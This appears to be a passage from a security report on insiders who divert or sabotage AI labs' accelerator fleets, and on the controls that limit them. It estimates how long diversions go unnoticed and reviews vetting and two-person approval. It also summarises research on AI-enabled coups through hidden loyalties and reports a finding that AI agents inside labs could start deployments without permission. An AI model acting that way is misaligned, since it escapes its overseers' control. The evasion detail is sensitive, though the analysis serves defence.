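| FLOP in 21 days | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Compared with GPT-4 | 7% | 73% |
| Compared with Grok 4 | 0.3% | 3% |
| Cost of renting the same computing | $2.8–3.6 million | $28–36 million |

The rental costs use two mid-October 2026 prices from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The $2.74 price is an index of actual transactions, and the other, $3.53, is the median advertised rate. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) lists H100s from different suppliers at $1.38 to $12.29 an hour, which would put the cost of the 1% diversion between $1.4 million and $12.4 million.

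Only the peak speed in this example is close to a known fact. It is roughly the H100's limit for 16-bit numbers, which are common in training. *Largest AI Data Center* gives a limit of 1,979 trillion operations per second for less precise 8-bit numbers, so an insider who could train in 8-bit arithmetic might nearly double the total. The 40% utilisation is an assumption that suits a well-tuned training job, and someone working alone and in secret might achieve less. The share diverted and the 21 days are much less certain assumptions.

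### Larger fleets

The example is now smaller than the largest AI data centres. In February 2025 the largest was Colossus 1, xAI's site in Memphis, with the equivalent of 200,000 H100s. By late May 2026 it was Meta's Prometheus site, with the equivalent of 760,000. The research group Epoch AI calculates that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

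A lab's fleet is usually spread across several sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing five labs were using at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents. This unit counts each chip by its peak speed relative to an H100, so one of Google's seventh-generation TPUs counts as about 2.3. The table applies the formula to those estimates, with the same 1% share, utilisation and 21 days. Its last row covers all the accelerators Google owns, including those it rents to customers.

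| Fleet | H100-equivalents | FLOP from 1% in 21 days | Compared with GPT-4 | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 4.5 × 10²⁴ | 22% | 0.9% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | 36% | 1.4% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 8.6 × 10²⁴ | 43% | 1.7% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 57% | 2.3% |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 63% | 2.5% |
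| All of Google | About 5,000,000 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 180% | 7% |

Some of these fleet sizes are very uncertain. Epoch's 90% range for Google DeepMind is 1 million to 2.5 million, because Google does not disclose how it divides its chips among the lab, its cloud customers and its other products.

The estimates are also almost a year old. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If it quadruples again in 2026, 1% of its fleet would yield about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three weeks, which is 2.5 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and 10% of that used for Grok 4. If the labs' own training runs grow at the same rate, the insider would get no closer to matching the newest models, but models of a given age would become steadily easier to replicate with a small, unnoticed share of a fleet.

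Diverting a larger share of the fleet does not necessarily give an insider more computing in total, because someone will probably notice it sooner. Suppose a company would discover a 10% diversion after two days, a 1% diversion after 21 days and a 0.1% diversion after 180 days. In each case the insider would get about a fifth of one day's computing by the whole fleet. A patient insider would therefore lose little by taking a small share, unless the work required many machines at once.

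### How long heavy use can go unnoticed

The 21-day assumption comes from a theft at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In March 2026 an outsider stole one of its API keys, a code that lets a program use a company's AI models. The thief used about $600,000 worth of model credits over the next three weeks, as METR (2026) disclosed in August.

An outsider stole an API key, but an insider's carelessness made the theft possible. A METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, through an application written largely by AI. A flaw in the application silently switched off its login check and left the server open to the internet for several days. The intruder asked one of the agents for its API key and got it. The researcher had no access to sensitive data, and the key worked only for models that were already public.

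METR gave three reasons for not noticing. Its staff regularly run experiments that use huge amounts of computing, and they were used to strange error messages from testing unreleased models. Its usage dashboard did not show everyone the requests that the model's developer rejected for exceeding the rate limit. The developer had also provided the credits for free, so METR received no bill and had no natural ceiling on its spending. At the time, METR had no way to set a limit on that kind of key.

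Conditions are similar inside an AI lab, where researchers run large, irregular experiments and do not pay for them. Unlike METR, the lab pays for the computing.

The METR theft was smaller than the diversion in the worked example. At $2.74 an hour, $600,000 would rent about 430 H100s for three weeks, or 0.2% of a 200,000-accelerator fleet. The thief probably used fewer H100s than that, since the price of model access normally includes a margin over the cost of compute. The case is therefore better evidence that a diversion of 0.2% could go unnoticed for three weeks than that one of 1% could.

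Theft of accelerator time is harder to notice when normal use is heavy. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes a team of three developers in Mexico who normally spent about $180 a month on AI services. A thief used their API key to run up about $82,000 in two days. One of the developers called it "obvious abuse", and it was obvious because the account was so small. Diverting 1% of a large fleet's capacity would raise its use by only one percentage point. Data centres already leave much more than that unused. Epoch AI puts their average power consumption at 60–80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance.

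Strictly, the last term in the formula should be the time until the insider loses access, which can be much later than detection. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) describes an xAI employee who accidentally published a key that gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models, some unreleased. GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for exposed keys, warned the employee on 2 March 2025. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team.

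A quick response does not always keep losses small. Railway, which hosts applications, removed an intruder in October 2026, the day after the break-in began, but the intruder had already copied customers' keys. The unauthorised use came to an estimated $740,000, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*.

### What limits each role

The roles described at the start of this report differ in how many machines they give access to and in who would notice misuse. The figures below are assumptions for a fleet of 200,000 accelerators, meant to show how the limits work. A real company's numbers could easily be several times higher or lower.

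| Role | Accelerators | Time | FLOP | Compared with GPT-4 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher with a quota | 200 | 90 days | 6 × 10²³ | 3% | Quota |
| Scheduler administrator | 2,000 | 21 days | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 7% | Other users |
| Cloud platform engineer | 20,000 | 2 days | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 7% | Billing |
| Executive | 20,000 | 180 days | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 6 times | Colleagues who question the project |

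The researcher's figures assume that a team has a quota of 2,000 accelerators and that one member uses a tenth of it for work hidden inside legitimate jobs. The team would get its results a little late, but researchers are used to such delays. Epoch estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. In such a lab, an extra experiment would look ordinary.

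A researcher could also exceed the quota with low-priority jobs, which the scheduler would evict whenever someone else needed the machines. Repeated evictions would badly delay the training of a large model, but they would matter less to someone running many copies of a finished model, because each copy can stop and restart without affecting the others.

The person whose name is on a job may not have meant to run it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents working inside labs could plausibly start small deployments without human permission, though not highly robust ones.

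A scheduler administrator can raise a quota or a job's priority, so the main limit on diversion is whether the people who lose accelerators notice and complain. On a full cluster, diverting 2,000 accelerators delays the approved work that would have used them. If that loss falls evenly on 50 teams, each is short 40 accelerators, which could pass for ordinary congestion. Diverting 20,000 would leave each team short 400, and some teams would probably complain within days.

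Scarcity makes complaints more likely, because teams that struggled to get their machines are likely to keep track of them. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares renting a cluster to buying drugs, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) reports that GPU-hour prices had risen by about 30% so far that year.

The network also limits what an administrator can do with diverted machines. Accelerators that train one large model have to exchange results constantly over fast links. If an administrator takes 2,000 idle machines in small groups across several buildings, those machines can run separate copies of a model but would train a single large one slowly. To get 2,000 machines close together, the administrator would probably have to displace another team's job, and that team would ask for an explanation.

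A cloud platform engineer may be able to reach a much larger fleet than any lab researcher. Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, or roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. About half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent from several companies, so an engineer at one supplier can interfere only with the compute that supplier provides.

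A cloud company's accounts make a large diversion hard to hide, because 20,000 H100s earn about $1.3 million a day at $2.74 an hour each. If the engineer takes machines that a customer has rented, the customer will notice that they are missing or slow. If the machines are unsold, sales staff will soon be looking for them. The table therefore assumes that the diversion lasts only two days.

The engineer could best hide a private job on machines that have no customer yet. CoreWeave, a cloud company, said in May 2025 that it first earned revenue from hardware about three months after delivery, though this had fallen to weeks by the end of the year. The chips can't run anything until technicians install them, but the technicians then test them with heavy workloads before handing them over, and a private job could look much like a test.

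### Executives who can order an allocation

Executives face the weakest technical limits because staff carry out their allocations as normal work. Each allocation appears correctly in the company's records, so the misuse goes undetected until someone asks what the project is really for. The table therefore assumes a time to detection of six months instead of a few weeks.

Company leaders do reallocate very large amounts of computing. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, by then about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second site. The deal was an ordinary commercial contract, not misuse, and was worth up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. Three weeks of Colossus 1 at 40% utilisation comes to about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than 40% of the estimated training compute for Grok 4 and more than any administrator could take in secret.

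*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, examines what the leaders of an AI company or a government could do with such control. People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Davidson and his colleagues argue that advanced AI could replace them, which would remove one of the main obstacles to a coup.

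"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. Leaders could replace human staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. Someone could build hidden loyalties into AI systems that others later rely on, including military ones. Or the group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a coup, run cyberattacks or develop weapons.

Diverted compute matters most when a small group has exclusive access to a model, because compute limits how many copies the group can run. Training a model to have a hidden loyalty also takes compute, but possibly not much, since the insider could alter a model that the company has already trained.

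The argument depends on AI systems much more capable than most present ones, and critics have challenged it on that point and others. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do not discuss Forethought's paper, but their reasoning about advanced AI in general applies to it. They distinguish what an AI system can do from the power it has over the world, and they expect organisations to take decades to adopt AI in important work. On this view, an executive with a highly capable private model would still have no army or official authority, and the government could cut off the model's electricity.

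Forethought could reply that institutions may adopt AI faster under military or commercial competition, and that a hidden loyalty would spread with each adoption. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how quickly governments and armies will depend on AI systems. Safeguards would still be needed if adoption were slow, but there would be time to develop them.

The distribution of compute also makes a coup from inside one lab harder. The world had about 16 million operational H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, under Epoch AI's central assumption about installation delays. OpenAI used 10–15% of them, so an executive who diverted a tenth of its fleet would have controlled about 1% of the world total. The rest of the world would still have had roughly 90 times as much compute (D/A ≈ 90).

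Most of the remaining machines were busy with other work, so this is less reassuring than it sounds. And if the lab's unreleased model were far better than anything the defenders had, running it on 1% of the world's compute could be as useful as running the defenders' models on a much larger share.

An executive's orders still have to pass through other people. Finance staff see the cost, administrators see the job, and researchers may recognise that the project makes no sense. At $2.74 an hour, the executive's allocation in the table would cost about $237 million to rent, so the executive would need a plausible explanation for it. Staff are a weaker check when there seems to be a good reason for the project to be secret. AI labs often restrict knowledge of their most important work, so staff may be used to assigning machines to a project they know only by a code name.

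### What the compute is worth with and without model weights

An insider who has compute but no model weights would have to train a model or find one elsewhere. The 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the worked example is too little to train a competitive new model, but enough to train a much smaller one or run experiments that test stolen research methods. Training a model would take the full three weeks, so if the company noticed after ten days, the insider would have only an unfinished checkpoint.

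But the insider could start with a model whose developer has published its weights. Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that open models such as DeepSeek's were not too far behind the leading ones in quality. The insider could run one on diverted machines straight away, or use the computing to train it further for a particular purpose. However, anyone else can download the same model, so the diverted compute would provide only more copies of it.

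An insider who also had a trained model's weights could use the diverted accelerators to run it, which takes far less computing than training it. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and producing one token takes about two FLOP for each weight used. Suppose the model uses 100 billion weights per token and utilisation is only 10%, since generating text is usually less efficient than training. The 2,000 diverted accelerators would then produce about a million tokens per second, enough to run 20,000 copies at once at 50 tokens per second each.

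The insider could use those 20,000 copies from the first day until the company noticed. For example, an insider who used them to search for software flaws and lost the machines after ten days would keep everything found by then. Ten times the compute would support 200,000 copies, although not every task can use that many.

People can often exploit a model without copying it. The key that the xAI employee leaked, for example, would have let a stranger query unreleased models. According to iTnews, Railway suspected, but had not confirmed, that thieves sold its customers' stolen keys to people who wanted to query commercial models on a large scale and train copies from the answers. If Railway is right, enough unauthorised use of a model can partly substitute for having its weights.

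An insider's version of a model may also be more dangerous than the public one. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* explains that researchers often test "helpful-only" variants, which lack the restrictions of released models. Someone with access to one would not need to trick it into helping with a cyberattack. The most serious threat is therefore a person who can both assign machines and use an unrestricted model. Administrators normally can't use such a model and researchers normally can't assign machines, but an executive could gain both powers by giving instructions.

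### Why it is easier to stop a fleet than to use it

An insider needs only a moment's access to stop accelerators and can succeed even if everyone notices afterwards, whereas using them requires going unnoticed for as long as the work takes. Three accidents show how much a single authorised change can do.

On 28 February 2017, an Amazon employee was investigating a slow billing system in S3, the company's storage service. Following an established procedure, the employee ran a command to remove a few servers, but entered one input incorrectly and removed many more. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, two essential subsystems then needed a full restart, which Amazon had not done in its larger regions for many years.

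S3 in northern Virginia took four hours and 17 minutes to recover fully. Other Amazon services that depended on it also failed, and customers had trouble starting new virtual servers. For the first two hours Amazon could not update its public status page, because the software for editing that page relied on S3.

Facebook's outage on 4 October 2021 lasted about six hours and affected all of its services. Santosh Janardhan, then in charge of the company's infrastructure, explained the cause in *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021). During routine maintenance, engineers issued a command meant to assess the capacity of the network connecting Facebook's data centres, but it disconnected them all. An auditing tool should have blocked the command, but a bug prevented it from doing so.

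The same failure also disabled many of the tools engineers would have used to repair it. The company had to send people to the data centres, where physical security slowed them down and prolonged the outage. An insider who understood these dependencies could cause the same problem deliberately.

The Google Cloud outage on 12 June 2025 began with a change to policy data. Two weeks earlier, Google had added a feature to the software that checks whether a request is within its quota. Engineers released the new code region by region as a precaution, but the faulty part never ran during the rollout because it needed a particular policy change to trigger it. The change that triggered it contained blank fields. According to Google's incident report, quoted in Willison (2025), the data spread worldwide "within seconds" and the checking software crashed repeatedly in every region.

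The change that caused the Google Cloud outage was an automated quota update, according to TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*, so it was not an employee's typing error. But anyone with permission to edit the quota data could have had the same effect. Google made the change at about 10:45am Pacific time. GitLab, which stores and manages software code, reports in its *Incident Review* that its own disruption began five minutes later and lasted almost three hours.

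Google's existing virtual servers kept running during the outage, according to BTW Media, because the failure affected the control plane and not the machines it manages. A training job on those servers could probably have continued until it needed something from the control plane, such as a replacement for a broken machine. To stop such jobs immediately, an insider would have to shut down the machines, disconnect their network or cut their power.

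Stopping accelerators and diverting them can deprive the company of similar amounts of accelerator time. If an insider stops all 200,000 accelerators in the worked example for six hours, the company loses 1.2 million accelerator-hours. Diverting 1% of them for 21 days uses about 1 million. The insider would have to hide the diversion for those three weeks but may need only one command to stop the accelerators.

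An insider who stops the fleet gains no computing time, however, and the company gets its machines back. In all three accidents, the staff who caused the problem were also trying to fix it. A saboteur could instead choose the worst moment, delete backups or interfere with recovery. The former Cisco engineer's deletions are an example of sabotage on a smaller scale. Six hours without accelerators would mostly be an expensive inconvenience for an AI lab, but it could matter much more if the lab were using its own models to help repel a cyberattack.

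After the 2017 outage, Amazon changed its tool to remove servers more slowly and to refuse any command that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity. It made these changes to catch typing errors, but they would also hinder a malicious employee who was allowed to use the tool but not change it.

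## Technical controls on a single administrator

Google, Amazon and Microsoft have each published accounts of how they limit their own administrators. The controls they describe go well beyond single fixes like the one Amazon made after its 2017 outage, and are meant to stop an administrator from changing important systems or opening customers' data alone. Outsiders have checked little of what these accounts describe. The controls are designed mainly to protect data and do less to stop someone from diverting accelerators or shutting them down.

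### Google's second approvals and checked code

On Borg, Google's cluster manager, engineers get power over a service by belonging to a "production role". Members can read or delete the role's data and run code with its authority. In *How Google protects its production services*, last updated in June 2024, Google describes replacing permanent membership with eligibility. To get the role's powers, an eligible engineer must request them and give a business justification. For the more sensitive services, they must also cite an ongoing emergency. Another authorised employee must then approve the request, a control called multi-party authorisation. The membership typically lasts less than a day.

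Google wants engineers to be able to do most work without such membership. They make changes through automation or through "safe proxies", tools that carry out a fixed set of commands on their behalf. An engineer can check how much computing a service uses without asking anyone, but needs a second person's approval to shut the service down or delete its data. According to a Google book on secure systems, the proxies can also limit how fast someone restarts machines. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), a talk by two Google engineers, gives both accidents and malice as reasons for the approach. Its examples include an engineer who mistypes a cluster's name and one who brings down a service on purpose.

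An insider could try to avoid these controls by planting code in a service. By default, Google requires at least one engineer other than the author to approve a code change. An isolated build system then builds the program from the reviewed code and signs a certificate recording which source code it used. Before starting a job, Borg checks that the program and its settings meet the rules for that service, even if the person submitting the job has permission to run it. Google calls this Binary Authorization for Borg. Google also checks running jobs against the current rules at least once a day.

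Google logs every command sent through a proxy, every temporary membership and the full text of emergency command-line sessions. It keeps the source code of checked programs for at least 18 months. For the most sensitive roles, staff review each grant of access afterwards.

Services without sensitive data can use looser rules or turn off the code check. Google also says that human review before deployment is poorly suited to developing machine-learning code iteratively, so it uses alternative controls, which it does not describe. A researcher who stayed within their quota could therefore probably run a private job without a colleague reading the code first.

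Administrators face tighter limits because Google applies its strictest settings to Borg itself. But Google's published examples of risky commands are shutting down services and accessing or deleting data, not raising a job's quota or priority, so it is unclear whether a Borg administrator acting alone could still divert machines.

### Amazon's servers without a login

Amazon has removed the administrator's login from its rented servers. Its Nitro System combines special cards, a security chip and a small hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine into virtual servers. The cards handle networking and storage separately from the processors that run customers' work. Amazon says no person or system can log in to these machines, read a virtual server's memory or open its encrypted storage. In a statement quoted by AWSInsider (2024), it extended this promise to data that customers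 send to GPUs and to Amazon's own AI chips.

AWS staff maintain the servers through a limited set of administrative commands, none of which can access customer data. Each request to run a command must carry a token, a temporary digital pass tied to the administrator's identity and to particular machines. Approval mostly happens before a request is made, because engineers store the rules for issuing tokens as code and a colleague must review any change to them. AWS logs every request, including failed ones, and monitors the logs for suspicious patterns.

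These details come from *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), an outside review that AWS commissioned from the security firm NCC Group. The reviewers concluded that the design fully supported seven security claims, including the absence of a login. Liguori announced the result for Amazon in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, calling it a validation of the claims. That slightly overstates the result, because the reviewers relied on Amazon's documents and interviews with its engineers, and did no practical tests. They could not guarantee that Amazon had built the system as designed.

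The review also left out most of the control plane for EC2, Amazon's server-rental service. An insider would need this part to divert or stop many machines. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, the control plane relays commands to launch and terminate virtual servers, and the hypervisor assigns accelerators to them. Someone must be able to change the software that issues those commands.

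Redford and Kuan did find one protection against large-scale disruption. Quotas limit how many systems an administrator can affect by misusing the administrative commands. AWS chose a design in which a malicious act should do about as much harm as a minor hardware failure. How well this protects the fleet depends on the size of the quotas, which the review does not give.

In June 2026 Amazon added a mathematical proof that part of its Nitro system works as specified. The proof covers the operations that start, run and remove a virtual server (Saidi, *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*) and is 330,000 lines long (Wilson, 2026, *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*). Unlike testing, which checks particular situations, it covers every possible one, provided that assumptions about the hardware and the programming tools hold. It establishes that nobody unauthorised can read or alter a virtual server's private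 data, but not that the server will keep running. It applies only to machines with Amazon's Graviton5 processor.

Nitro is meant to keep out Amazon's staff, so an AI lab's own administrators may still be able to log in to the servers the lab rents. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* suggests that customers with very sensitive data shut out their own staff too by starting servers from a specially configured image.

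### Microsoft's temporary access and customer approval

Engineers who run Microsoft 365 have no permanent privileged access to its live systems or to customer data. Microsoft requires them to justify each request for access and get an authorised manager's approval. An automated system called Lockbox then gives them limited rights for a limited time.

Customers who use an additional service called Customer Lockbox have the final say on access requests that involve customer content. Each request gives the customer's name, the support case number and the time the engineer expects to need, according to Microsoft. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, the customer's approver can read the original support request before deciding. If nobody answers within four days, the access request expires and Microsoft gets no access. If the customer agrees, Microsoft logs the engineer's access and ends it automatically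 when the time runs out, according to Microsoft's *Identity and access management overview*.

A customer can rarely judge whether an engineer needs to see particular data, but it can check whether anyone in its own organisation asked for help, so an insider who invented a support case would risk exposure. The check is weaker when Microsoft says it found the problem itself, because the customer then has no request of its own to check against.

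Topedia's *New admin role in Microsoft Entra* (2026) reports that 42 Azure services supported these requests by June 2026. Microsoft had just introduced a role for approving them. Previously, some requests needed approval from a global administrator, one of the most powerful accounts a customer has, which gave customers a reason to grant that access to more people than necessary.

Microsoft concedes that it could bypass Customer Lockbox, its customer-approval service, in a handful of emergency or legal situations (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). Google offers a similar service, but during an outage its engineers can open customer data without the customer's approval. Google logs this access and, for many services, shows the customer the log. Neither service is designed for an employee who stops a customer's machines without opening any data, so only the cloud company's internal controls would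 apply.

### Confidential computing on accelerators

Companies routinely encrypt stored files and network traffic, but a processor normally has to decrypt data before working on it. Someone who controls the machine may then be able to read the data from memory. AWS defines confidential computing as the use of special hardware to protect code and data during processing, including from the company that runs the machine.

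The main processor encrypts the server's memory with a key that the machine's administrators cannot read. On some AMD processors, each virtual server has its own key, according to AWS. An accelerator needs further protection because data travels to it from the main processor. In its confidential mode, Nvidia's H100 encrypts that traffic and blocks outside software from reading the GPU's memory. The H100 does not encrypt that memory, which is in the same package as the chip and is hard to tap.

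Encryption alone does not tell the owner of a model what software is running on a distant machine. The owner can find out through attestation, which works roughly as follows:

1. As the machine starts, its hardware computes a digital fingerprint of each important piece of software.
2. The owner sends a random number. The hardware signs the number and the fingerprints with a secret key that only it holds, so nobody can reuse an old report.
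3. The owner checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software.
4. If everything matches, the owner sends the key that decrypts the model weights.

An administrator who copied the stored weights would get only an encrypted file. If they altered the owner's program to send the weights elsewhere, attestation would reveal that its fingerprint had changed, and the owner would withhold the key. This protection depends on the administrator not also controlling the list of approved software, and it cannot detect flaws in that software.

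Confidential computing does not prevent someone from switching the machine off. The cloud company still supplies the power and the network connection, and its control plane still decides which jobs start and stop. An administrator could end a confidential job without being able to read it and give its accelerators to another job, which would be enough for an insider who wanted only the computing power. The insider could also run their own work in confidential mode, so colleagues could see how many accelerators it used but not what it was calculating.

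Security specialists usually divide their goals into confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping systems uncorrupted) and availability (keeping services running). Confidential computing helps mainly with the first two. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider availability well protected by market incentives because outages cost companies revenue. Those incentives encourage a company to prepare for failures but have little effect on an angry employee with permission to stop machines. The three goals don't cover diverted compute well, since a private job might run without revealing secrets, corrupting models or interrupting services.

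### What a second approver adds

Suppose a company has 200 administrators, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being malicious. The chance that at least one is malicious is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18.1%. The chance that exactly one is malicious is 200 × 0.001 × 0.999¹⁹⁹, or about 16.4%, so the chance of two or more is about 1.7%. Requiring two people for every sensitive action therefore reduces the chance that the company employs enough malicious administrators to carry one out by about a factor of ten.

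The real benefit could be larger because two malicious administrators may not know about each other, and one who approaches the wrong colleague risks being reported. The company can also require the approver to come from the requester's team. With 20 teams of ten, the chance that any team contains two malicious members is about 0.09%.

However, the calculation assumes that administrators turn malicious independently and that honest ones always refuse bad requests. The table drops those assumptions one at a time. The last two rows assume that any two malicious administrators can find each other.

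| Situation | Chance that a bad action can go through |
|---|---|
| One person can act alone | 18% |
| Two people must agree, and honest approvers never make mistakes | 1.7% |
| A lone malicious administrator has a 10% chance of recruiting a colleague | 3.4% |
| An honest approver accepts a bad request half the time | 9.9% |

Recruitment is plausible because colleagues may share a grievance, or the same foreign government may approach several of them. An insider might also steal a second person's login instead of recruiting anyone. Google makes this harder by requiring staff to sign in with a physical security key as well as a password to access customer data. But a security key doesn't stop a colleague from helping willingly. A colleague scanned Ding's badge for him, and an administrator might approve a friend's request just as readily.

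Approvers may grant requests out of habit, since someone who sees dozens of legitimate ones a week will probably stop reading them closely. If an approver wrongly accepts 5% of bad requests, an insider who can try 20 times without consequences has a 64% chance of getting at least one approved. A company should therefore investigate suspicious requests that approvers refuse. Google tries to reduce the number of requests by automating the work behind them, so that staff can check each one that remains.

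Requiring the approver to come from the same team makes approval out of habit more likely, because teammates trust each other and want to finish the same work. An approver from another team would be more independent but might not understand the request. Neither arrangement helps much if the order comes from an executive and the approver works for that executive.

### Emergencies and the people who maintain the controls

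Break-glass access is emergency access that bypasses normal approval, with a log for staff to review afterwards. Companies need it because the approval system can fail. Facebook's 2021 outage, for example, disabled the company's repair tools, so engineers had to go to the data centres in person.

Google lets one person log in to a machine without approval only when staff are otherwise locked out. It keeps the keys for this access offline, on tamper-resistant hardware, and records the whole session. A developer can also override the code check in an emergency by giving a justification. The software then saves a copy of the code and notifies the central security team and the team responsible for the service.

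These notices should reveal a private training job, but they may come too late to prevent a shutdown. An insider could also cause a small outage to justify emergency access. A separate team could reduce that risk by confirming the emergency before releasing the keys.

Nitro has no emergency bypass, according to Redford and Kuan. Amazon can do without one because customers can usually move work from a failed server to another. A company has no substitute for its only identity system or control plane, so those systems probably need some form of emergency "break-glass" access.

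The engineers who write the controls are harder to restrict. Google treats changes to its code-checking rules as code changes that need review, and Amazon does the same for its permission rules. But reviewers can miss a deliberate fault, especially if it looks like an ordinary mistake. The faulty code behind Google Cloud's 2025 outage reached every region before anyone noticed, and an engineer could have written something similar deliberately to cause an outage.

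### Technicians and contractors

Google plans for an insider who is already on the data-centre floor. It removes or disables exposed ports, encrypts stored data and encloses some racks in locked cabinets. Sensors report tampering, and an open cabinet door followed by an open machine case might count as a high-risk event. The system can then wipe sensitive data, cut the rack off from the network and move its work elsewhere.

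Google claims that an attacker who reaches a machine still cannot extract any data. The same defences would not keep the machine available, because a technician who opened the case could cause the system to isolate the rack. Losing one rack would affect a small part of a large fleet, but damage to a building's power or cooling could stop far more machines, and encryption would not prevent it.

Contractors can have the same access as employees but work for a company with different hiring rules. Google uses outside firms for some customer support and assesses their security beforehand. Google says it also keeps some servers in data centres owned by other companies. An AI lab that rents from several cloud companies depends on each one's contractors. Temporary permissions limit what a contractor can do through software, but not what someone with a key to the electrical room can do there.

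### The cost in outages and research

Requiring a second engineer's approval slows down repairs. At the earlier price of $200,000 an hour for a 100,000-GPU training job, a ten-minute wait would cost about $33,000. That is much less than the $1.2 million cost of a mistake that stops the job for six hours, but a company would pay it often if routine repairs needed approval. Automatic limits are better for routine repairs because a tool can block an attempt to restart too many machines at once without involving a second engineer.

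Amazon's engineers cannot log in to its servers, so they cannot examine a rare fault on the server where it occurs. They have to reproduce it with the customer on separate test machines, which Amazon admits can be less convenient.

Requiring a second person's approval is harder for research jobs. Suppose a lab's 1,000 researchers each start five jobs a day and a colleague spends 15 minutes reviewing each one. The reviews would take 1,250 hours a day, the full-time work of about 156 people. This helps explain why Google exempts some experiments, and why a second approval makes more sense for unusually large jobs, higher priorities and access to model weights. Any size limit would have to apply to a person's total use, or an insider could avoid review by splitting a large job into small ones.

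Isolating untrusted work also uses computing power. Google reports that running a program in a sandbox, which restricts what the program can reach, can reduce efficiency by a double-digit percentage. It gives no figure for accelerators. If the loss there were 10%, a fleet of 200,000 would in effect lose 20,000 accelerators all the time, ten times as many as the 2,000 an insider might secretly take for three weeks. A company could justify that loss only if it were protecting something more valuable than machine time, such as model weights.

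### Which cases the controls would have stopped

The judgements below assume that each organisation had used the controls described above and configured them well. The allegations against the ByteDance intern and Alfozan remain unproven.

| Case | Most relevant control | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson, data theft | A narrower role for the firewall | Would have stopped most of it |
| Thompson, mining | Limits on creating new servers | Would have reduced it |
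| Ding | None on production systems | Little or none |
| ByteDance intern | Code review before each training job | Might have stopped it |
| Cisco | Expiring access; second approval for mass deletion | Would probably have stopped it |
| CSIRO and NSF mining | Automatic detection of mining | Would have shortened it |
| Sarov mining | Locked ports and alerts for new connections | Would probably have exposed it sooner |
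| Alfozan | None on production systems | None |

These controls would most clearly have worked in the Cisco case. Temporary access would have expired long before Ramesh deleted the servers, and even with a working key he would have needed a colleague's approval to delete them.

Nitro and Customer Lockbox would not have hindered Thompson, because they restrict the cloud company's staff and she used customers' credentials. Short-lived access limits how long a thief can use one credential, but Thompson could copy a lot of data before it expired.

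Google runs automatic detectors for bitcoin mining on customers' virtual servers. A similar detector might have caught Khoo at CSIRO before his mining slowed the computers, but it would be less useful against secret AI training at a lab.

Whether code review would have worked at ByteDance depends on whether the company had the resources to review research code. Tian allegedly tampered with a research project, the kind of work that Google may exempt from review before deployment. Ding's job already allowed him to read the documents he copied, so he didn't need to tamper with anything.

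## Vetting and monitoring staff

A company has to assess people as well as commands to guard against someone like Ding, who copied documents he was allowed to read. It can verify applicants' identities, ask employees about their outside interests, match each employee's access to their job, watch for warning signs and cut off access when someone leaves. Malicious employees are probably rare, though, so most of the people these checks flag will be honest.

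### North Korean applicants and identity checks

North Korea sends trained IT workers to apply for remote jobs abroad under false names, and identity checks can have difficulty catching them. The workers send their pay to North Korean government agencies, and some also steal data or extort their employers. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*, the schemes raised nearly $800 million in 2024.

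Nobody knows how many workers are involved. Help Net Security's *Elite members of North Korean society fake their way into Western paychecks* (2026) gives 3,000 to 10,000 overseas workers for 2023 and more than 100,000 for 2024. The larger figure covers several industries, so the number of fake programmers did not necessarily rise tenfold. But the number of companies they have got into may be growing quickly. *Hidden In Plain Sight*, by the law firm Holland & Knight on Mondaq, cites reports that this number more than tripled in a year.

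The security firm Nisos (2026) investigated one group after a suspected member applied to it for a job as an AI architect. The group had at most 22 members, who sent at least 166,893 applications, took part in more than 21,645 interviews and received at least 76 job offers, or about one offer for every 2,200 applications. Many of the rejections were probably for ordinary reasons rather than suspicion. A group that can apply with so little effort can still get offers when nearly all its applications fail.

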